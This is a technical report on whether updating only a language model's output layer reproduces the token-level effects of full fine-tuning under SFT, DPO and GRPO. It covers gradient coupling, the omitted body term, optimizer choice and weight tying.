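# Output-layer updates as a stand-in for full fine-tuning of language models: when they agree and how to check

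## What the output-layer shortcut is and what it is meant to reproduce

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, and even a mid-sized model has several billion of them. To learn what one training step did and which pieces of training text were responsible, researchers often analyze only the output layer, the last matrix in the network. This shortcut, an output-layer proxy, takes little compute and gives results that are easy to interpret. Whether the results match those of training the whole model depends on which effects of training are being compared.

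### From hidden state to probability

In this report, "the body" means everything before the output layer. The body turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The output layer W holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, the model multiplies that token's row by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Papers also call W the unembedding matrix, the LM head, the readout or the classifier.

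Suppose a model has the hidden state (2, 1) and a vocabulary of three tokens, with output-layer rows (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (1, −2) for "maybe". The scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising only the score of "no" by 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. "Yes" and "maybe" each lose about 30% of their probability, although their scores stay the same. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that when one score changes, the probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same proportion.

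A token's score depends on both the hidden state and the token's row in the output layer, so changing either can change the score. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from early in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model. The hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet" gave "is" a higher score than "are" with the output layer from that same point in training, but a lower one with the output layer from the end of training. The paper splits any change in a score into three parts: one from the change in the hidden state, one from the change in the token's row, and one from the two changing together. If only the output layer changes, the first and third parts are zero. This split also applies to fine-tuning, but the size of such gaps may not carry over, because the paper studies pretraining, when the output layer is still taking shape.

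### What a training step pushes up and down

Training uses log-probabilities because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability gives, for each parameter, how fast the log-probability would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. A plain gradient step moves all the parameters a short way along a weighted sum of these gradients, with positive weights for tokens to be made more likely and negative weights for tokens to be made less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses this form to compare the main fine-tuning methods, which differ in which tokens they include in the sum and how they weight them.

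Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. It aims to raise the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it, with the same positive weight on every answer token. No token gets a negative weight, but other candidates at the same position lose probability because the probabilities must sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It pushes the log-probabilities of the preferred answer's tokens up and those of the rejected answer's tokens down, with equal strength. The push weakens as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows relative to the gap under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. The loss depends only on this gap, so both log-probabilities can fall while the loss decreases, as long as the rejected answer's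 falls further.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method commonly used to train models for mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a checker scores them, often with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Each answer is weighted by its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the incorrect ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a failed answer is pushed down with the same weight as the mistake. If all eight answers are correct, or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and no answer is pushed up or down.

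### The token change

The weights describe the pushes an update applies, which can differ greatly from the token changes that result. The token change, written Δ log p, is a token's log-probability after the update minus its log-probability before it, given the same preceding text.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the token change for every token in GRPO batches on mathematics problems by running the model over the same answers before and after a step. They counted a token as boosted if its log-probability rose by more than one millionth, suppressed if it fell by more than that, and stable otherwise. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own advantage, and correct and incorrect answers had very similar shares of boosted and suppressed tokens. Most of this pattern went away when the researchers removed the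 incorrect answers from the update, which suggests that tokens interact because training on one changes parameters that others also use. The effect of training on one token upon another is called their coupling.

More worryingly, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Someone who could predict such token changes could drop the training pairs responsible or soften particular penalties before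 training.

Predicting the change for each token also helps show whether an update makes the model more or less certain, which an average over the batch would hide. In the three-token example above, slightly raising the score of "yes" would concentrate the distribution, while slightly raising the score of "no" would spread it out. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* derives the dividing line between the two cases, a probability of e to the power of minus the entropy, which is about 0.43 here.

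### Why the shortcut is attractive

Measuring the total token change needs no proxy. Cheng and colleagues took the step, ran the model again and subtracted. Working out how much of one token's change came from another takes more computation. To first order, that contribution is the inner product of the two tokens' gradients times the second token's weight and the step size, and a full gradient has one entry for every parameter in the model.

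Llama-3-8B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and about 8.03 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the full gradient for one token takes up 16 gigabytes. The output layer has 4,096 × 128,256 entries, or about 525 million, which is 6.5% of the model. Its gradient for one token can be stored in far less space than that, because it is the outer product of two vectors: the hidden state and a vector of prediction errors with one entry per vocabulary token. Together these contain 132,352 numbers, about one sixty-thousandth as many as the full gradient. Both vectors come from a forward pass, without backpropagation through the body of the model.

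Cheng and colleagues used 256 answers per gradient update. If each answer had 500 tokens and the model were Llama-3-8B, storing every token's full gradient would take about 2 petabytes, while storing the vectors for the output layer would take about 34 gigabytes. Some analyses also need the effect on every candidate token at a position, not just the one in the text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, describes calculating this directly as infeasible for models of around 7 billion parameters, because it requires multiplying matrices whose dimensions are the vocabulary size and the parameter count. For Llama-3-8B, one such matrix would have about a quadrillion entries.

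The output-layer shortcut takes less compute than full fine-tuning and is also easier to interpret. The inner product of two output-layer gradients is the product of two factors, the similarity of the hidden states and the similarity of the prediction errors, so a researcher can see why two tokens affect each other. A researcher can't get this explanation from the inner product of two full gradients, which is a single number summed over billions of parameters.

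### Three practices under one name

"Output-layer" and "last-layer" analyses come in three kinds, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about another.

Some researchers freeze the body of the model, take a training step on the output layer alone, and examine the resulting model. This is called a head-only update. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, made it the first stage of a reinforcement learning recipe and trained all the parameters in the second stage. Cheng and colleagues compared head-only updates with full updates on the same answers as a check.

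Others train the whole model as usual and compute gradients for the output layer alone to explain what the training did. This analysis leaves out the contribution of changes in the body. Cheng and colleagues mainly use the proxy this way, and this use needs the most justification because it tries to explain a full update.

In the remaining practice, theorists replace the body with one of two opposite assumptions about hidden states to make the mathematics tractable. The first is that hidden states stay fixed, which Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* to work out the size of the first fine-tuning step. The second is that each stretch of text has a hidden state that training can change directly, as if it were a parameter. Razin and colleagues assume this, as do Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *On the Effect of Negative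 Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. The second assumption is usually called the "unconstrained features model", but Ren's thesis uses that name for both, with hidden states fixed in the analysis of DPO and trainable in the analysis of GRPO, so a reader has to check which parameters the derivation allows to change.

The two assumptions lead to the same coupling for most pairs of tokens. If every text has its own free hidden state, training on one text cannot change the hidden state of another, so any effect between them must pass through the output layer they share, just as it would with fixed hidden states. The exception is a pair of tokens that follow exactly the same text, such as the first tokens of a preferred and a rejected answer. These share a hidden state, which training changes if hidden states are free. The agreement on other pairs probably explains why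 Cheng and colleagues could credit their proxy to Deng and colleagues, who had started from a different assumption. But it is not evidence that either assumption is right about a real model. A real model's body computes all its hidden states with the same parameters, so a training step on one text changes the hidden states of others, and both assumptions leave that out.

### Four things a proxy may have to reproduce

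At a minimum, a head-only update should raise and lower the same tokens as a full update. Sign agreement measures the share of tokens that move in the same direction under both. Cheng and colleagues put it at about 0.7, compared with the 0.5 expected from unrelated updates that each raise half of the tokens.

Someone who wants to find the ten most harmful training examples, or the tokens with the strongest influence on a given answer, needs a correct ranking of effects but may not need their exact values. The order of effects is usually harder to get right than their direction, but a proxy can get either one right without the other. Suppose a full update changes three tokens by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. A proxy that gives +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2 has every direction right but the order wrong. One that gives +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4 has the order right but one direction wrong. Researchers who need both therefore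 have to test both.

Matching the size of each change is harder still than matching its direction or order. A proxy that made every change a tenth of its true size would pass any test of direction or order. A researcher could correct that error with one constant, but not an error whose factor varied from token to token. Errors in size also affect counts of boosted and stable tokens. With the threshold of one millionth, a token that rises by five millionths under a full update is boosted, but a proxy that put the rise at half a millionth would class it as stable.

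The hardest target to reproduce is the model's behaviour after long training, and accuracy on a single step is weak evidence of success there. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so an omission that hardly matters in one step can build up over thousands. Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, while their hidden states stayed almost unchanged. The hidden states drifted only after orders of magnitude more steps. A theory with fixed hidden states can fit the first phase but cannot describe this later drift.

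Tomihari's two-stage recipe is a more direct test, since it compares head-only training with the full training that follows. On Pythia-2.8B, with GRPO and an automatic reward model, the head-only stage raised the reward only a little, and the full stage then raised it a lot. The output-layer rows that changed most also differed. Under ordinary GRPO, they included those for "bringing", "Several" and "Conduct". In the head-only stage, they included those for the end-of-document marker, the line break, "Supplementary" and "Ibid". The head-only run would therefore have been a poor forecast of both the reward from full training and which tokens' rows would change most. However, this is one model and one reward, and a longer head-only stage might have raised the reward more.

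## What the output-layer gradient captures and what it leaves out

An output-layer proxy keeps the effect of changes in a token's row and leaves out the effect of changes in the hidden state. For one small gradient step, the two effects add up, because the part that comes from both changing together shrinks with the square of the step size. We can therefore write down what the proxy omits and work out when the omission matters.

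### From a training step to pairs of tokens

Let g_j be the gradient of token j's log-probability with respect to all the model's parameters. Cheng and colleagues treat a GRPO step as moving the parameters by (η/N) Σ_k A_k g_k, where η is the step size, N the number of tokens in the batch and A_k the weight on token k. GRPO also multiplies each token's gradient by a ratio of new to old probabilities and clips that ratio. This only rescales or removes a token's gradient, so they fold it into A_k. If the step is small, the token change is the inner product of the token's own gradient and the parameter move:

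Δ log p_j ≈ (η/N) Σ_k A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩

The token's own term in this sum is A_j times the squared length of g_j, so it has the same sign as A_j. The other terms come from coupling with the rest of the batch. A token with a positive advantage becomes less likely when the sum of those other terms is negative and larger in magnitude than its own term.

Tomihari considers the error of this approximation negligible in reinforcement learning because learning rates are small and trainers often cap the length of the gradient. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, and Tomihari used one ten-millionth. The error could still determine the direction for tokens whose positive and negative entries almost cancel.

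### The gradient of the output layer

The log-probability of a token o is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. If π is the model's predicted distribution, raising the score of o by a small amount ε raises the log-probability of o by (1 − π(o))ε, while raising the score of another token v by ε lowers the log-probability of o by π(v)ε. These rates of change form the vector of prediction errors, r = e_o − π, where e_o is 1 for o and 0 for every other token. Each score is a row of W multiplied by h, so the gradient for the row of token v is r(v) times h, and the gradient for the whole output layer is the outer product r hᵀ.

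In the earlier example with "yes", "no" and "maybe", the hidden state was (2, 1) and the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training on "no" gives r = (−0.67, 0.76, −0.09). The row for "no" moves towards (2, 1), the row for "yes" moves away from it almost as far, and the row for "maybe" hardly moves. The squared length of this gradient is about 5.11, so a step of size 0.01 should raise the log-probability of "no" by 0.0511. Recomputing the softmax after the step gives a rise of 0.0506.

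For two tokens j and k, the inner product of these gradients separates into the two similarities mentioned earlier:

⟨r_j h_jᵀ, r_k h_kᵀ⟩ = ⟨h_j, h_k⟩ × ⟨r_j, r_k⟩

If two tokens' hidden states are at right angles, neither token affects the other through the output layer. If the hidden states have a positive inner product, the tokens help or hinder each other depending on their errors.

*ResRL* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for reasoning, derives the same factorisation but takes the absolute value of each factor. It uses the result to limit interference between correct and incorrect answers by controlling how similar their hidden states are. Absolute values are enough for that purpose, but they discard the sign, which is needed to predict token changes.

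### Two positions with the same token

Expanding the product of the error vectors gives

⟨r_j, r_k⟩ = 1[o_j = o_k] − π_j(o_k) − π_k(o_j) + Σ_v π_j(v) π_k(v)

where 1[o_j = o_k] is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For two positions with the same token o, Cheng and colleagues simplify this to (1 − π_j(o))(1 − π_k(o)). Their simplification keeps only the entry for o in the final sum and drops the entries for all the other tokens. The exact value is

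(1 − π_j(o))(1 − π_k(o)) + Σ_{v≠o} π_j(v) π_k(v)

Suppose the model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at one position and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) at the other, and the first token of the vocabulary appears at both. The short form gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It drops the sum 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the exact value is 0.74.

The dropped sum measures how much the likely alternatives to o overlap between the two positions. Training on o at one position lowers the scores of the alternatives there, and if the same tokens are likely alternatives at the other position, o's probability rises there too. The sum is never negative, and it cannot exceed the short form, because multiplying out the short form gives the same products plus those that pair different tokens. The exact value therefore lies between one and two times the short form.

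Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that confident tokens couple weakly still holds. If the model gives one of the two tokens a probability of 0.99, the error factor is at most 0.02. But the short form can put pairs in the wrong order. In one pair, the model gives the token 0.5 at both positions and the remaining 0.5 to a single other token, the same one at both positions. The short form gives 0.25, but the exact value is 0.5. In another pair, the model gives the token 0.4 at both positions and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others, and both formulas give about 0.36. The short form therefore ranks the second pair above the first, which reverses the exact order. Anyone who has stored the error vectors can compute their inner product directly instead of using the short form.

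### Two positions with different tokens

Cheng and colleagues argue that pairs of different tokens contribute little, because the model usually gives each position's token a small probability at the other position. This fits their measurements, in which non-negligible error factors came mainly from same-token pairs, and most factors were zero even among those pairs.

The argument fails when two different tokens are alternatives at the same position. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5 after the same text, their error factor is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, equal in magnitude to the 0.5 that each token has with itself. Both tokens also share the same hidden state, so a difference in hidden states does not weaken the effect. GRPO routinely produces such pairs because any two different answers to a prompt share the same text until they diverge. If one answer is correct and the other incorrect,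 penalising the token in the incorrect answer raises the probability of the competing token in the correct one.

Training on one token can also raise the probability of another. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.1 each and a third 0.8, the error factor between the two unlikely tokens is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.66 = 0.46. Training on either one moves probability from the third token to both of them. A negative weight reverses this, so penalising one unlikely token lowers both and raises the third. Ren calls this reversed case the squeezing effect.

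Even very small couplings between different tokens can add up. With 100 equally likely tokens after the same text, a token has an error factor of 0.99 with itself and −0.01 with each of the other 99, and these sum to zero. More generally, when a model samples token k from its own distribution, r_k averages to zero over the tokens it might have sampled, because π_k is the average of e_o. The average coupling of k with any given token is therefore also zero, so the positive couplings from samples that match the given token are balanced by the couplings from samples that don't.

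Keeping only same-token pairs leaves out the offsetting contribution from different-token pairs. The resulting error is limited in GRPO, because positive and negative advantages already cancel much of both contributions. If all the sampled answers had positive weights, the omission would make tokens appear to raise each other far more than they do.

### The part that goes through the body

The body's gradient depends on how its parameters move the hidden state. Let J_j be the matrix of derivatives of h_j with respect to the body's parameters. The gradient for token j is then J_jᵀ Wᵀ r_j. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the error vector into a direction for the hidden state, and multiplying by J_jᵀ turns that direction into parameter changes. Adding the body's inner product to the output layer's gives the full coupling:

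⟨g_j, g_k⟩ = ⟨h_j, h_k⟩⟨r_j, r_k⟩ + r_jᵀ W J_j J_kᵀ Wᵀ r_k

The first part is the output-layer term and the second is the body term. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derived this split for text classifiers, and Tomihari later applied it to reinforcement learning. Tomihari calls the output-layer term the "Representation component" and the body term the "Gradient component". These names are easy to misread because both terms come from gradients, and the "Representation component" leaves the representations fixed. The split is exact if the output layer shares no parameters with the body, but some models share parameters between the two.

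*GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning data, writes the body's gradient in the same way and then drops J to save computation. This leaves the inner product of Wᵀ r_j and Wᵀ r_k, which compares how the two errors would push the hidden state. It does not account for whether updating the body's parameters on one text would also change the hidden state for the other. Because the product approximates the body term, a result about it would not carry over to an output-layer proxy.

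The output-layer term links two texts only through the number ⟨h_j, h_k⟩, which multiplies every token's error equally. Training on "cat" after one text can therefore raise the score of "cat" after another, but not the score of "kitten". The body term can raise both, because the same change in the hidden state raises the scores of tokens with similar rows in W.

A small example shows how this can change whether a token's log-probability rises or falls. Suppose "cat", "kitten" and "car" have the output-layer rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and two different texts both have the hidden state (0, 0, 1). All the scores are zero, so each token has a probability of one third. If a step trains on "cat" after one text, the output-layer term raises the log-probability of "cat" after the other text by 0.67 per unit of step size and lowers those of "kitten" and "car" by 0.33 each.

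Suppose the step also moves the hidden states of both texts in the same way, so that J_j J_kᵀ is the identity matrix. The body term then changes the log-probabilities by +0.58, +0.31 and −0.89. For "kitten", it almost cancels the output-layer term, and the log-probability falls by only 0.02. If the body term were twice as large, the log-probability of "kitten" would rise by 0.29, and an output-layer proxy would wrongly predict a fall.

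The body term can also make training on one text affect another when their final hidden states are at right angles. For instance, the body might use the same parameters to copy a name from earlier in both texts. The body term can also make training on one occurrence of a token lower the probability of another occurrence of the same token, which the output-layer term cannot do while the hidden states have a positive inner product.

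### How large is the body term?

The body receives the error only after Wᵀ has reduced it from one number per vocabulary token to one number per entry of the hidden state. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that the part of the error that Wᵀ maps to zero has 95–99% of the length of the whole in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. That is about what one would expect for a random vector, whose lost part would have about 98% of its length in Llama-3-8B.

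The part of the error that never reaches the body still trains the output layer, because the output layer's gradient, r hᵀ, contains the whole error. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) tested how much this matters in a small byte-level language model. Removing that part from the output layer's update, while leaving the body's gradient intact, raised the average validation loss over three runs from 2.26 to 2.89. The output layer's gradient therefore contains information that matters for training and is missing from the body's gradient.

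The body term can be more than a few percent of the coupling, despite the 95–99% figure. The surviving part of the error passes through J, which covers all the body's parameters, and both J and W appear twice in the body term, so even a small surviving error can have a large effect.

Tomihari and Sato measured the balance between the body and output-layer terms in RoBERTa-base, a text encoder, on the CB dataset. They summed each term's contributions to the changes in an example's class scores. In ordinary fine-tuning, the norm of the body's total averaged about 20% of the norm of the combined total. When they trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning, the norm of its weight matrix W grew from about 0.95 to 24.8, and the ratio rose to 100%. This happens because the body term grows with the square of W's size, while the output-layer term does not depend on W's size.

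Neither percentage can be assumed to hold for a language model, whose output layer has a row for every vocabulary token and has already been pretrained. The percentages do show that the balance can shift from one extreme to the other as the scale of W changes. Changes in that scale may be unimportant during reinforcement learning, since Tomihari found that the average norm of the output layer in Pythia-2.8B was 0.9892 both before and after GRPO.

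### Why the output-layer term favours the sampled token everywhere

The output-layer term links two texts by a single number, the inner product of their hidden states. Tomihari proves a consequence for steps that train on a sampled token with a positive weight. If no two hidden states have a negative inner product, the output-layer term raises that token's log-probability more than any other token's, whatever text comes before it.

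This holds because the sampled token has the only positive entry in r_k. Multiplying r_k by a positive number leaves that entry the largest, and if the number is zero, no token's score changes. Converting changes in scores to changes in log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's change, so their order stays the same.

Suppose a step trains the model to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The output-layer term will also raise "Paris" more than any other token after "The capital of Germany is". The increase may be smaller there, but the term cannot favour "Berlin" instead. The model has to learn that the answer depends on the country through the body term or from other training examples.

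Tomihari uses this result to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident, arguing that most sampled tokens are already likely. The result alone doesn't establish that confidence rises, because sampling a rare token produces a larger update. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and every sample earns the same reward, the updates cancel on average. Confidence rises on average only if the already likely tokens earn higher rewards.

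Tomihari found that the entropy of the first answer token fell during GRPO on Pythia-2.8B. It was also lower after training on high-reward data (1.52) than on low-reward data (2.44). These results are compatible with the explanation, but they come from full updates, so they do not isolate the output layer's role.

### How similar hidden states are in practice

Tomihari tested the proposition's assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states for 500 prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, the mean was 0.606, the standard deviation 0.085 and the minimum 0.247. In Qwen2.5-3B, the mean was 0.656, the standard deviation 0.324 and the minimum 0.042. No pair had a negative similarity, so the assumption held throughout the sample.

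However, the sample was narrow, since all the prompts came from one dataset and the hidden states came from the prompts alone. Prompts in a chat format end with the same marker, which probably makes their hidden states more alike than those in the middle of an answer. Cheng and colleagues compared tokens within answers and found that the inner products were generally positive there too, and larger between occurrences of the same token.

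The two models have similar mean similarities but different spreads. In Pythia-2.8B, most similarities lie within about 0.17 of the mean, so through the output-layer term a training token affects other texts roughly equally, apart from differences in the lengths of the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, the least similar pair has about one sixteenth of the average similarity, so the term's effect can vary much more between texts, though only in strength and not in direction.

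Similarities from other layers can't replace these measurements. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity of random pairs of hidden states at every layer of 21 base models. It generally exceeded 0.85 in the middle of the network, but in four of the five model families it dropped sharply in the last two layers. Using a figure from the middle layers would therefore make the output-layer term seem less sensitive to context than it is.

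Two hidden states can also be highly similar without the model treating their texts as alike in meaning. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens' internal representations. A coupling calculation has to include those dimensions because they are part of the output layer's gradient, though a researcher studying meaning might remove them. Any component that all hidden states share acts like a bias, so training on a token after one text raises that token's score after every other text.

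Near-identical hidden states limit how finely the output-layer term can distinguish between examples. In Tomihari and Sato's RoBERTa experiment, the hidden states had an average similarity of 0.997 before fine-tuning. The matrix of output-layer terms between examples had a rank of 18, compared with 608 for the body terms, so it contained far fewer independent patterns. Yet on that task, predicting the classes from the output-layer matrix alone gave a test accuracy of 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% from the body matrix alone.

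### When the omission cannot change a token's direction

Whether a token rises or falls depends on the total over the batch. Let O_j be the weighted sum of the output-layer terms between token j and every token in the batch, and let B_j be the same sum for the body terms. To first order, the full change for token j is proportional to O_j + B_j, while the proxy keeps only O_j.

The proxy gets the direction wrong only when the body sum B_j has the opposite sign to the output-layer sum O_j and is larger in magnitude.

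This condition can fail even if every body term is much smaller than the matching output-layer term. Suppose a token couples with two others, and the weighted output-layer terms are +5.0 and −4.8, while the body terms are +1.0 and −1.5. Each body term is less than a third the size of its counterpart, but the output-layer sum O_j is +0.2 and the body sum B_j is −0.5, so the token falls although the proxy predicts a rise. Such near-cancellation is likely in GRPO, where correct and incorrect answers share many tokens and have opposite weights. The proxy is most likely to be wrong for tokens whose output-layer sum is small relative to its individual terms.

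A researcher can find the two sums without a calculation for every pair. For a small plain gradient step, applying the update to the output layer alone and measuring the token changes gives O_j. Restoring the model and then doing the same with the body alone gives B_j.

The sign agreement of about 0.7 that Cheng and colleagues found gives a rough idea of the relative sizes of the two sums. If their signs were unrelated, they would match for half of the tokens, and the proxy would be right for all of these. For the other half, the proxy is right only when the output-layer sum is larger, so an overall agreement of 0.7 would mean that this sum is larger for only about 40% of those tokens. If the signs tended to match, the same agreement would require an even smaller percentage. This estimate assumes a plain gradient step, whereas an optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradient, which can also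 cause disagreements. Even so, the estimate suggests that the body term is often too large to ignore, and that a proxy may get the direction right for most tokens partly because the two sums often have the same sign.

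## How the optimizer and shared weights change the comparison

The formulas for the output-layer sum and the body sum assume that each step moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient and that the output layer is a separate, trainable matrix. Ordinary training often breaks one of these assumptions, so anyone comparing a head-only update with a full update first has to decide which optimizer to use and which parameters count as the output layer.

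### The same gradient under two optimizers

Under plain gradient descent, usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a step improves the objective to first order by the step size times the sum of the squared gradients. Each group of parameters contributes in proportion to the sum of its own squared gradients.

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves each parameter by α × m / (√v + ε), where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, the averages contain only one gradient g. After Adam corrects for the averages starting at zero, the move is α × g / (|g| + ε), which is almost exactly α or −α unless g is about as small as ε. Except for parameters with such tiny gradients, every parameter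 therefore moves almost the same distance, and the objective improves by about α times the sum of the absolute gradients.

Suppose the output layer has 9 parameters with a gradient of 1 each, and the body has 100 parameters with a gradient of 0.1 each.

| | Output layer | Body | Output layer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (squared gradients) | 9 × 1² = 9 | 100 × 0.1² = 1 | 90% |
| Sign step (absolute gradients) | 9 × 1 = 9 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 47% |

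Both rows use the same model, batch and gradient. A researcher using SGD would conclude that the output layer accounts for nearly all of the update's effect, while one using Adam would conclude that it accounts for less than half.

The output layer holds 6.5% of the parameters in Llama-3-8B. If every entry in its gradient were ten times as large as those in the body's, it would supply 87% of the gain under SGD and 41% under a sign step. Real gradients vary widely within each group, so these percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect. The more the body's gradient consists of many small entries, the more Adam raises the body's share of the gain.

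### What Adam does to coupling

Adam computes each parameter's update from that parameter's own gradients, so the output layer gets the same update in a head-only step as in a full step if both start from the same running averages. Measuring the output-layer sum and the body sum separately therefore still works with Adam.

However, those sums no longer divide into contributions from individual training tokens. Suppose one token gives a parameter a gradient of +1.0 and another gives it −0.9. The total is +0.1, and a sign step moves the parameter up by the full α. Leaving out the second token doesn't change this step, while leaving out the first reverses it. Under SGD, leaving out the second token would make the step ten times as large. The product of hidden-state similarity and error similarity therefore applies to SGD, not to sign updates.

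A sign step also changes how far each row of the output layer moves relative to the others. In the earlier example, training on "no" gave an error of 0.76 for "no" and −0.09 for "maybe", so SGD moves the row for "maybe" about an eighth as far as the row for "no". A sign step moves both rows equally far. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, many rows for tokens with almost no chance of appearing would move as far as the row for the trained token, except where their gradients are as small as ε.

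After the first step, Adam's updates also depend on earlier batches. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between Adam's running average of gradients, m, and the next gradient, and found 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Adam commonly keeps 90% of the old average at each step. If successive gradients were unrelated and equally long, the part of m from earlier batches would be about twice as long as the part from the current batch. In reinforcement learning, a token may therefore move largely because of batches that the coupling sum does not include. Both updates in a comparison should start from the same averages, either saved from training or reset to zero, and the write-up should state which.

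Gradient clipping can also distort the comparison. If a trainer caps the length of the gradient, the full gradient may exceed the cap when the output layer's part alone does not. Clipping then shrinks the full SGD step but leaves the output-layer step unchanged.

Rounding can also distort a one-step comparison. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the values nearest to 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of one millionth, Adam's first update to a weight is more than a hundred times smaller than that gap. Rounding to bfloat16 in the forward pass would erase most such updates and exaggerate the few that crossed a rounding boundary. Keeping the weights and the forward passes in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

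### The optimizers behind the published figures

In their masking tests, Cheng and colleagues left chosen tokens out of the loss and measured the effect on other tokens. They used SGD without momentum, at a learning rate of 0.1, and gave the reason described above, that Adam's first step would obscure the differences in size between tokens' contributions.

The rate of 0.1 can't be compared directly with the rate of one millionth in their training runs if those runs used Adam, as the small rate suggests. SGD multiplies its rate by the gradient, so a parameter with a gradient of 0.00001 moves equally far under SGD at 0.1 and under Adam's first step at one millionth. Smaller gradients produce smaller moves under SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues measured √v, Adam's estimate of gradient size, across the parameters of a model in reinforcement learning and found a standard deviation of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.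 A parameter with a gradient of that size would move about one fortieth as far under SGD as under Adam's first step. The masking tests therefore concentrated the step on the parameters with the largest gradients rather than simply using an enormous step.

SGD is arguably a realistic choice here because, although it usually trains transformers poorly in supervised learning, Mukherjee and colleagues found that it matched AdamW in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested each at two answer lengths. SGD had the higher average score in five of the six comparisons.

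Optimizers that reach equal scores can still make different updates. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, and SGD changed about 0.01%. Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that Adam's rescaling matters less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because √v varied 22 times less across parameters. The smaller variation does not by itself show this, because Adam divides by √v, and the effect depends on how much √v varies relative to its typical size. If all the gradients were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation of √v would be too, but the rescaling would be as strong as before.

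The masking results are therefore good evidence about reinforcement learning with SGD. Applying them to training with Adam requires assuming that the same tokens still influence each other when the body's many small gradients count for more. Repeating the masking with Adam would test this assumption, preferably over several steps and starting from Adam's running averages in an actual training run.

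It is unclear which optimizer produced the sign agreement of 0.7. Cheng and colleagues call the full update in that test "a standard full-parameter GRPO step" and don't name the optimizer. "Standard" suggests that they used the settings of their training runs, but they used SGD for other tests in the same appendix. If they used SGD here, the figure is direct evidence about their coupling formula, which assumes SGD. If they used Adam, the figure shows how well a head-only Adam step predicts a full Adam step, but not how well the formula predicts either step.

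### When the output layer is also the input table

A language model also has an input embedding, a table with one row per token that turns text into vectors for the body to process. Some models use the same matrix for the input embedding and the output layer, which is called weight tying. This saves memory, especially in small models, where a second matrix would be a sizeable fraction of the model.

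In a tied model, a step on the output layer also changes the input embeddings. Suppose training penalises "therefore" in a failed answer. The step moves the row for "therefore" to lower its score, so wherever the word occurs earlier in a text, the body receives a different vector. This changes the hidden states that follow, which the researcher meant to hold fixed.

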